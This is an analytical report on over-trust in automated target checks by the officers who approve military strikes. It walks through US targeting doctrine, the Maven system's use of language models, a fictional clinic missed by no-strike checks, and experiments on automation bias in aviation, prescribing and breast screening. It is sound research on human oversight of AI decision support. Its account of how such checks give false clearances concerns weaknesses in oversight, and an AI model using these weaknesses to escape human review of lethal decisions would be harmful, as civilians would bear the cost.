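# Over-trust in Automated Target Checks by the People Who Approve Strikes

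## How a target is approved and what a machine clearance says

A fixed target usually passes through several people before an air force or navy strikes it. Analysts propose it, intelligence agencies may review the evidence behind it, and operations officers and lawyers compare it with the commander's orders and the law of war. A commander or delegated officer, whom this report calls the approver, then accepts it for attack. Software now helps with most of these steps. It can search images for military equipment, compare a location with lists of hospitals and schools, and estimate the harm a weapon would do nearby. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that people may rely on such programs so much that the human becomes only "a passive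 approver of system recommendations".

The United States has made much of its targeting procedure public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which applies to all the services, gives an overview. Two Joint Chiefs of Staff instructions, *Target Development Standards* (2016) and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), give the details. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer, July 2024 version of the no-strike instruction, so some details may have changed.

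In a fictional example, a three-storey building stands at the edge of a provincial town in a country at war with the United States. An analyst at a US headquarters correctly believes that soldiers assemble drone engines on the upper floors. But a doctor opened a clinic on the ground floor eight months ago, and nobody in the US military knows about it.

### Nomination and vetting

The analyst nominates the building. The building gets an identifying number and an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages for intelligence, images, planning data and legal notes about it. A web service can compile the folder on request from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as the Pentagon's authoritative store of general military and target intelligence. Staff at the joint headquarters check the entry and send it back with reasons if it is incomplete.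 If it passes, the building becomes a candidate target.

Software may well have found the building before the analyst did. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, gathers satellite images and other data in one place, marks possible targets and helps staff plan attacks on them. It began as a Pentagon experiment in computer vision, and the Pentagon has since added language models, including Anthropic's Claude. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with detections already marked.

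In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report these figures in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* and found no more recent public ones. The gap may have closed since then, because the field changes quickly.

The next step is vetting, which reviews whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate. The headquarters sends its request to four agencies: the CIA; the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA); the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery; and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. They look at nine elements, including the building's location, function and significance, and the sourcing of the intelligence. Under the rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an agency can concur, concur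 with comments, nonconcur or abstain. It normally has ten working days to respond, or at most 48 hours if the request is urgent. A vetting session should cover about 20 candidate targets so that people have time to assess them.

Each agency votes only within its own kind of intelligence, and only on whether the building does for the enemy what the record claims. Objections to attacking it are raised at a later step. Four agencies can therefore concur on a building that has a clinic downstairs. The imagery agency, for example, can confirm that the building contains a workshop without being asked whether it also contains patients.

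People cast these votes, but software can produce something that looks similar. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a scenario in which a system combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts and gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. A confidence level of, say, 95 percent reflects some of the same things that vetting checks, but one system calculates it from its inputs. Vetting draws on the separate judgment of four agencies, any of which might hold a report that the others lack.

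The building may also skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that vetting's importance "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders against forgoing it. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted a passage in bold type from the same instruction on the strategic damage that careless target development can do in extreme cases. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated vetting as optional. They reasoned that requiring it for every target would strain the agencies, so commanders should save it for targets with a high risk of mistaken description or a possible dual use, military and civilian. That is a sensible use of analysts' scarce time, but nobody knows that the building has a dual use, so nothing prompts anyone to request the vetting that might have revealed it.

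### Validation, protected sites and civilian harm

Validation is the review of whether attacking the building would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may fight. Operations officers and lawyers conduct the review. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the joint force commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require validation twice, first to make the building valid for planning and again, closer to the attack, to make it valid for engagement. Someone who sees only the word "validated" needs to know which validation it refers to.

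Each command also limits how old the supporting intelligence can be. A target whose intelligence is older than that comes off the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns. A program can track the age limit more reliably than a tired officer, and it can link the building electronically to the objective an attack would serve. The legal test of proportionality is a different kind of task. Someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

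Staff must also check whether the building is on the no-strike list, the register of places protected by international law or the rules of engagement. The regional commander approves this list, and a no-strike coordinator should manage it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one division of the DIA keeps the data on schools, religious and cultural sites, water facilities and similar places, while the agency's medical intelligence centre handles the categories for hospitals and clinics. Someone would have had to notice the fictional clinic and create a separate record for it.

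If it had done so, the case would have gone differently. Under the 2018 doctrine, when a listed site is next to or inside a military target, the commander must analyse the likely harm and ask for the site's removal from the list before anyone may lawfully authorize a strike on it. Removal is possible, because a hospital or school can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but people would have had to argue for it.

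The target lists and the no-strike lists are both stored in MIDB, so software can easily compare them. But a gap in that database can affect both the description of the target and the search for protected sites.

Analysts then estimate the civilian harm, a step the military calls collateral damage estimation. Only trained analysts may do this, and the basic course lasts five days. The method has five levels, starting with tables of how far each weapon's effects reach and ending, where necessary, with a casualty estimate that uses population density. In the scenario from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the target is about to move and the only munition at hand has a larger blast radius. The software recalculates the estimate, and the commander and the military lawyer weigh the added risk against the chance that the target escapes.

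These numbers depend on what the analyst already believes about the building. In their 2015 revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to make clear that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst making the estimate. The analyst relies on others' word that the upper floors are a workshop and that the ground floor is too. The software will leave out patients whom nobody has recorded, however carefully it models the blast.

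Lawyers take part throughout, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a military lawyer immediately available and in consultation at every level of command. The lawyer can ask whether the building makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and whether destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". For the workshop, both answers are probably yes. For the attack as a whole, proportionality may depend on the clinic, and the lawyer is reading the same folder as everyone else. Defense One mentions Pentagon pilot programs for AI legal advice, but for contracts rather than targets.

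### What reaches the approver

The commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and may approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. Under the doctrine, staff condense the "extensive, detailed" folders into short target briefs and then present the plan with the reasons for it. So the approver may see a paragraph or a line about the building, along with the results of the checks. If the likely civilian harm exceeds limits the regional command has set, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

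After a target is approved, planners are supposed to confirm before the attack that it is still where the record puts it and still worth striking. Commanders must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Targets that appear during the fighting go through a faster sequence, in which staff find, fix and track them before anyone decides to engage. This leaves far less time to answer the same questions.

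Published doctrine firmly leaves the decision to a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a decision to strike where civilians may die will not rest "solely" on a "mechanistic or numeric process", and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". During the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, DefenseScoop reported. Yet Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, governs weapons and, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, does not cover software that only advises.

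### Three forms of clearance

Along this chain the approver sees clearances, which are machine outputs that a reader can take to mean "this target has been checked". They come in three forms, which differ in how much the approver can learn from them.

An explicit pass is a positive result shown on the screen, such as a green tick beside "no-strike list", or written in the folder. For example, if no civilian objects lie within the first-level radius around a target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the folder to state this. An explicit pass at least shows that something produced a result, and a good display also shows when it was produced and from which data.

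With a silent pass, the approver infers the result from the absence of a warning. The map shows the building and no red marker near it. The approver sees the same map whether the software searched and found nothing, the search failed, the search never covered this area, or the warning went to another officer's screen.

The vetting rules require staff to keep an agency's missing answer visible. If an agency fails to vote in time, staff may not enter "abstain" on its behalf. They must record that no response came, document their efforts to get one, and brief the commander or the officer who validates targets on the gap. Software could follow the same rule by displaying "search not completed" where it would otherwise display nothing.

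The third form is the overridden warning, which a person dismissed so that the target could go forward. Suppose the software flags that the latest satellite image of the fictional building is older than the command allows. An analyst dismisses the flag because the building looks unchanged in drone video from the day before. This may be good judgment, but if the approver's screen shows no sign of the warning, the approver cannot tell that there was one or that a colleague dismissed it alone. It helps a great deal if the target's record includes the warning, the name of the person who dismissed it and the reason.

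A false clearance is a clearance for a target that somebody should have stopped. It can take any of the three forms. Software can issue one while working as its designers intended, as it does for the fictional building.

### What "no match" means

"No match on the protected-site list" means that the program compared the building's position or identifying number with the entries in one copy of the list and found no entry that fitted its matching rule. An approver who concludes that no protected site is there must assume that someone noticed any clinic there, entered it with the right coordinates and kept the copy current, and that the program searched a wide enough area. Concluding that no civilians are there requires further assumptions, because civilians also gather in places that are not on any list, such as bus stops.

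The assumption about age is perhaps the weakest. The 2016 instruction lets peacetime planning staff go five years between reviews of a target's graphics, unless the command sets a shorter interval, and three years between reviews of a plan's target list. In a crisis, they are to recheck the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations start. A clinic that opened eight months ago may therefore not have been there at the last peacetime review. Kane and Chaudhry include outdated intelligence among the failures that the evidence so far suggests contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

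The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the same weakness in weather data, which can pass from one machine to another and reach a user who knows neither its limits nor whether a forecaster has looked at it. That user may then make a risky targeting decision based on "inaccurate or expired information". The Joint Chiefs recommend asking the relevant experts whether the automated data suits the purpose, but this takes time, which has become scarcer.

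### The pace of recent operations

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to military fact sheets and statements used in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts that at ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models to Maven raised the number of targets it can process in a day from around 1,000 to 5,000. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which retells an extract from her book, attributes the 5,000 figure to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

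Some accounts confuse these numbers. Hvylya reports that US forces hit 5,000 targets a day, but Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House count as just over 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so 5,000 is better understood as a capacity. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 of the first day's targets, but Maven did not necessarily find them that day. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, so people may have reviewed many of them without time pressure. Still, at the session size the 2016 instruction recommends, vetting 1,000 candidates would take 50 sessions, and vetting 5,000 would take 250.

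Manson also told GZERO Media about an army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. He was working at an earlier step than the approver of the strike on the fictional building, who has a short brief, four votes to concur, a valid status, no match on the protected-site list, a low estimate of civilian harm and a lawyer with no objection. The clinic opens at eight in the morning. The approver can't repeat all the work behind those results without losing the time the software saved, but has to repeat some of it to add more than a signature.

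## When relying on a clearance becomes over-trust

An approver who has time to repeat only part of the work behind a clearance must trust the rest. Researchers have studied this kind of trust in machines since at least the 1980s, often among pilots and doctors, and most of the terms for its failures come from that research.

### Automation bias and complacency

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes its main definition from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in highly automated cockpits. On that definition, automation bias leads to errors because people use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They accept the machine's answer as a mental shortcut and stop looking for other information.

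The errors come in two kinds, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this research. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. If the software shows no warning about the clinic in the fictional building, an approver who never looks for a clinic makes an omission error. If the software labels a bus depot as a missile store, an approver who accepts the label even though the photographs show buses makes a commission error.

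Complacency, a term related to automation bias, means watching a machine less closely because one assumes it is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. For an approver, they differ mostly in setting, since complacency describes how an officer supervises the software over a busy shift and automation bias describes how the officer decides about one target.

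One of Skitka's experiments shows how large the effect can be. In a simulated flying task, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when a response was due. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the students using it followed 3.92 times on average.

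Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The students were pressing buttons with nothing at stake, and an approver has more time and a lawyer to consult, so we can infer little about targeting from the size of the effect. The pattern is more likely to carry over, with the aid improving the total but making people much worse on the few events it missed.

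### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, distinguishes compliance with a warning system from reliance on it, a distinction that fits clearances well. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as acting when the warning sounds and reliance as holding back from action as long as it stays silent. People who sleep soundly in a house with a smoke alarm are relying on it, and they are complying if they run outside when it goes off. An experiment in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that people trust a warning system in these two separate ways, and Meyer later built an analysis on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

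According to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), too much compliance produces commission errors and too much reliance produces omission errors.

A clearance is mainly a matter of reliance. This is obvious for a silent pass, where the approver sees no red marker and moves on. An explicit pass, such as a green tick, is more visible, but it also means that the software found nothing, and the approver responds in the same way, by not looking further. Under Skitka's definitions, acting on a wrong green tick may count as a commission error, but the lapse is the same. Compliance matters elsewhere in the process, for instance when software proposes a building and an analyst clicks "accept", or when it flags a target and an officer drops it.

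Targeting reverses one feature of the usual examples. A pilot who relies on a silent warning light does nothing, and the danger is that action was needed. An approver who relies on a clearance also omits something, the checking, but the strike then goes ahead.

### What a pass is worth

A checking program's clearances can be very reliable even when most of its flags are false alarms. In an invented case, staff nominate 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. The program flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 sound ones. It clears the remaining 886, of which 4 are wrong. Suppose also that an officer who spends ten minutes on any target has an even chance of spotting an error if there is one.

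| Group | Targets | Wrong | Share wrong | Officer hours per wrong strike averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nominated | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 17 |
| Flagged | 114 | 16 | 14% | 2.4 |
| Cleared | 886 | 4 | 0.45% | 74 |

A pass lowers the chance of error from 2 percent to about 0.45 percent, but officers may well come to think the program is bad because six out of seven warnings are false. An officer with limited hours should spend most of them on the flagged targets.

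Some reliance is therefore rational. Alberdi and colleagues call it "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a correct process of reasoning. Operators learn from experience that when a good tool flags nothing, there is usually nothing to find, so they search less. When the tool misses a case, they then miss it too, making an omission error without reasoning badly.

It may be reasonable, then, to scrutinize cleared targets less, but it is much harder to defend not scrutinizing them at all. The benefit of another look has fallen by a factor of more than four, but it was very large to begin with. Seventy-four hours, about two working weeks for one officer, is little time to spend to avoid bombing a clinic full of patients, unless the delay would itself lead to deaths, as it might if the target were a missile launcher about to fire.

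The figure of 0.45 percent also depends on things that the approver may not see, including how many bad targets went in and how the ten minutes are used. If a headquarters under pressure nominates more loosely, so that 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, the same program with the same accuracy clears 830, of which 20 are wrong. That is 2.4 percent, so a cleared target is now riskier than an unchecked one was before. An officer who uses the ten minutes to reread the folder that the program has already searched may catch nothing.

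An approver over-trusts a clearance when they cut their own scrutiny further than it justifies. How much it justifies depends on what the check covered, how often clearances of such targets are wrong, what another look could find and how much harm a mistake would do. Few approvers will have numbers as clear as these, but they can ask for rough ones.

The result of a single strike doesn't show whether the approver over-trusted the clearance, because an approver who checks carefully can still be unlucky, and one who checks nothing will usually avoid a bad result. Jovchevski and colleagues rely more on outcomes. They discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the system's. This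 made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. But when the experts switched, they could not have known which estimates would get worse. It makes more sense to judge the habit of switching as a whole, and it was probably slightly harmful, since it worsened more estimates than it improved.

### Accuracy and scope

People can misjudge a clearance in two ways. They can trust the check more than its accuracy warrants, for example by treating a program that catches 80 percent of wrong targets as if it caught nearly all of them. They can also assume the check covered something it never tested.

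Suppose that 16 of the 20 wrong targets among the 1,000 are on the protected-site list, and the other 4 are buildings with clinics that nobody has listed. The program finds every listed site and no unlisted one, so it still catches 16 of the 20, or 80 percent. Before the check, 4 of the 1,000 targets had an unlisted clinic, or 0.40 percent. Among the cleared targets, it is 4 in 886, or 0.45 percent. A clearance therefore gives no assurance about unlisted clinics, and the chance of one is slightly higher because the program has removed other targets. An approver who feels reassured about clinics by the 80 percent figure knows how accurate the program is but misunderstands what it checks.

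Designers of medical software have worried about the same misreading. Alberdi and colleagues studied a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays so that specialists do not overlook them. The designers meant the marks only as prompts to look, not as diagnoses. They did not intend the absence of a mark as evidence that a patient had no cancer, so a specialist who had already decided to call a patient back for tests was not supposed to change that decision because the tool had marked nothing.

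*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that still required an attentive driver, but the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He died after the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Knowing a system's limits may not prevent over-trust. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's then president tested Autopilot and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, adding that this was "not a recommended use".

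People can also rely too heavily on a machine even when they underestimate its reliability. The students in Skitka's experiment guessed that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, but they still missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who worked without it. Their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's. Students who made more errors did tend to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and took over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Asking officers how reliable they think a program is will therefore not reveal whether they over-trust it, so it is better to look at what they check.

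### Haste, obedience and carelessness

People sometimes approve bad targets for reasons other than over-trust in a machine. Some had no time to check, some were afraid to object, and some would have approved any target. These causes need different remedies, and real cases often mix them.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some targets. Other writers have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues call it wrongful use of the system, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything. That seems right about the analysts, but if commanders allowed only seconds because they thought the lists were good enough, then the commanders over-trusted the system. Haste can also worsen the effects of over-trust. In the pathology experiment,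 experts followed wrong advice no more often under time pressure, but their estimates got considerably worse when they did.

Obedience can look like trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A military equivalent would be an officer who studies a target properly, doubts the automated clearance, and approves the strike anyway because rejecting a cleared target means writing a long justification. This officer scrutinised the target adequately but failed to act on the doubts. The case is harder to judge after a year of such approvals, because the officer may no longer doubt the clearances. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people gradually become less willing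 to challenge a system, and get less practice at judging for themselves, when they are worse off for disagreeing with it.

Carelessness is the hardest to distinguish from over-trust. The natural test is whether the officer would have looked harder without the clearance. An officer who never opened the folders when they were on paper, and does not open them now, is careless, and the software has not changed that. Skitka's experiment used this comparison, and the 0.18 events missed without an aid measure ordinary inattention.

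But a machine can make people careless even when they do not trust it. Alberdi and colleagues compare this to "social loafing", people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task with others. Just knowing that the tool is there may be enough to cause it. In their breast-screening study, the tool made some specialists worse on some cases, and this could happen even when specialists openly said they mistrusted it. If a clearance makes an officer less careful in this way, that is over-trust by the test above, although the word "trust" does not fit well.

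Alberdi and colleagues also warn against blaming the person too quickly. Sorting through false prompts takes time and attention, which alone can make people miss things, including things the tool marked correctly. An approver who misses something for this reason was not relying on the tool.

### What a signature is for

How much of the approver's role a clearance can replace depends on what the approver's signature is for. The signature gives the military one more chance to catch an error, records a human judgement that the attack is justified, and makes someone answerable for the attack.

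Software can take over much of the error-catching because it can compare a building's coordinates with thousands of entries on a list faster and more reliably than any officer. If the approver's own look never caught anything that the software missed, dropping it would let no more errors through. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk and can give a false sense of security. The reason to keep the approver's check is to catch errors that the software can't find, such as the unlisted clinic.

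Judgement is different because the usual checks do not perform it. "No match" and "low estimated civilian harm" are inputs to the proportionality test, which someone still has to apply. A developer could build a program that displays "proportionate", and the argument below considers whether an approver could simply accept that answer.

A clearance can make responsibility harder to assign, even though it cannot take any itself. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers the US Patriot missile crew that shot down a British military aircraft in 2003 after the system identified it as an enemy missile. He asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. War crimes require a certain state of mind, which someone who sincerely believed the machine may not have had, so the more completely an operator trusts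 the system, the harder it may be to convict them. Kahn is less worried about responsibility in general, because militaries already have rules that assign it when ships run aground or planes crash, and she expects them to write similar ones for autonomous systems. The two views are compatible because a navy can relieve a captain of command for running aground without proving intent, whereas a war crimes court has to establish what the accused knew or intended.

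### Deference to an accurate machine

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an approver may do wrong by deferring to the software even when it is very accurate. They call it "weak" automation bias when someone fails to consult available evidence that contradicts the machine, and they regard this as a form of negligence. Their main concern is "strong" automation bias, which is following the machine after seeing such evidence.

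Jovchevski and colleagues begin their argument with the claim that human life has a worth that anyone who decides to end it must recognise, even in war. Machines cannot do this, so a person has to take part in the decision. Someone who merely stamps the machine's recommendation has not recognised that worth either. The person must be able to justify the attack with reasons about the particular building and the people in it. An approver who saw contrary evidence and says "I trusted the system because it is usually right" has given a reason about the system instead, and this would be just as irrelevant if the system were right 999 times in 1,000. Jovchevski and colleagues even find a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a fully autonomous weapon.

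One could reply that experts routinely defer to instruments. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely, which would endanger everyone on deck. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" but also "closely monitor" the launch, and they remain responsible for the aircraft. Few people would say that these pilots have failed in a duty to exercise judgement.

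Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something that people cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. But only part of target approval closely resembles a catapult launch. Engineers can test software that calculates how far blast fragments travel, because the answer is a physical quantity, but no instrument reading could show that software had wrongly weighed civilian deaths against military advantage. When a flight computer fails at launch, everybody on the ship also knows within seconds, whereas a military may never learn that a cleared building had patients in it. Finally, the approver would be letting software decide whether to attack, while the pilot lets the computer decide only how to take off.

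A more awkward objection is that approvers defer to people too. They take the word of imagery analysts and lawyers, often without seeing the underlying evidence, because those people are usually right. If that reason is acceptable for trusting a person, it is not clear why it is unacceptable for trusting a program. The best answer is probably that the approver can call the analyst to ask why and learn, for example, that the photograph is three months old. Some software can also show its sources, so this is a difference of degree that better design could reduce.

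Ignoring contrary evidence is in many cases a mistake about probability, so the moral argument isn't needed. Suppose that drone video shows a queue of people outside the fictional building at eight in the morning, and that such a queue would appear outside 60 percent of buildings with an unlisted clinic and 2 percent of other buildings. Among the 886 cleared targets, there would be queues at between two and three of the 4 clinics and at about 18 of the 882 sound targets. The queue therefore raises the chance that this building is a clinic from 0.45 percent to about 12 percent. This calculation already includes the program's good record, so that record is no further reason for the approver to ignore the queue.

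Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when an approver relies on a clearance that no available evidence contradicts. If there is no video and no record of the clinic, an approver who has asked what the check covered and looked for signs of civilians may approve the strike and be mistaken without having over-trusted the check.

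## What clinicians miss when an automated check stays silent

Prescribing software in hospitals does much the same job as the program that checks a target against the no-strike list. It checks each order against known dangers and shows a warning only if it finds one. If no warning appears, a clinician signs the order. Researchers can plant an error in an order, remove the warning and count the clinicians who notice the error, which nobody can do with a real strike.

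### An error without an alert

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, did this with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to treat nine invented patients, each with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. Each list contained one error, which could be the wrong drug, a harmful dose, a duplicate of another treatment or a drug that interacted badly with another on the list. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

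For three of the patients, the system gave no alerts, and the researchers told the students so. For three others, an alert appeared when the student entered the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, no alert appeared for the dangerous medicine, and a false alert appeared for a safe one. The students could always open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a respected drug reference, with one click. Their instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and added that "you should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference".

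| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous medicine (three medicines) | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| missed it (three medicines, with an interruption) | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| missed it (eight medicines) | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| missed it (all scenarios) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out a safe medicine (all scenarios) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

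Working alone, the students caught about half of the errors. With correct alerts they caught more than nine in ten, missing only errors where they had overridden the alert. When the alert failed to appear they caught only 22 percent, less than half of what they had caught without help. These misses are omission errors, and the missing alert was a silent pass that was also a false clearance. The researchers had not told the students which kinds of error the system looked for, so a student who saw no alert had to guess what had been checked, much as an approver has to guess what "no match" covers.

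The 77.8 percent figure probably overstates the effect of silence alone, because each of those scenarios also contained a false alert. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought the patient's problem was solved, especially after seeing several patients with exactly one error each. A scenario with a missing alert and no false one would have separated the two effects, but the experiment included none.

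Longer lists of medicines made no difference to the effect, and neither did interrupting students to make them calculate a dose. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. Without alerts, students missed about as many errors on the long lists as on the short ones, so the long lists may not have been harder. After an interruption, students could see where they had stopped because the half-finished order was still on the screen. An approver who takes a phone call between two targets may have no such reminder.

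### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Students may rely on software because they know little themselves, and more than half of these students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Specialists who read breast X-rays have much more expertise, but they also find fewer cancers when the software marks nothing.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 British readers examined the X-rays of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, along with printouts from a detection program called R2 ImageChecker. Another 19 readers saw the same X-rays without the printouts. The researchers chose cases on which the program did badly. It marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left nine with no mark at all. For the nine unmarked cancers,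 readers with the printouts called the woman back for tests 21 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for readers without them.

The program may not explain that whole gap. The researchers added the second group only after the first group's poor results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the program also did slightly worse on the ten cancers it marked correctly, at 81 percent against 90. That difference could be chance, but it may mean that this group was less inclined to call patients back. Subtracting those nine points as a rough correction leaves 16 of the original 25. Six of the 30 cancers were also probably invisible on the films. Without them, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33 and 54 percent, a gap of 21 points. The same correction reduces it to 12, which is still a large loss for people who read films every working day.

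All 20 readers with the program had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed around 30 percent of cancers. Here it missed two thirds, and nobody warned them. Ten of them later returned a questionnaire. Four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Commanders could easily make the same mistake and think targeting software has improved when it starts to raise fewer flags.

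In that earlier trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the program, which made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that the average hid opposite effects. For the 44 weaker readers, the program raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. Six readers is a very small group, and the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the data, so this result is only a hint. If the same holds for targeting, the software would do the most harm in hard cases, where a good officer's judgement matters most.

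These results come from software that is more than 20 years old, but the effect also appears with a modern commercial system. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with Lunit's AI software. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

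Each reader was compared with their own earlier performance, which avoids comparing unlike groups. But everyone used the AI in the second round, when they also called back fewer healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, raising their correct decisions on those women from 21 to 39 percent. Readers who had become more reluctant to call anyone back would produce both changes. A weak flag may also reassure people. The software scores how suspicious each mark is, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces the films of one healthy woman with three marks, none scored above 35 percent. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on her films without AI, and only two did with it. An approver might likewise read a faint warning as partial clearance.

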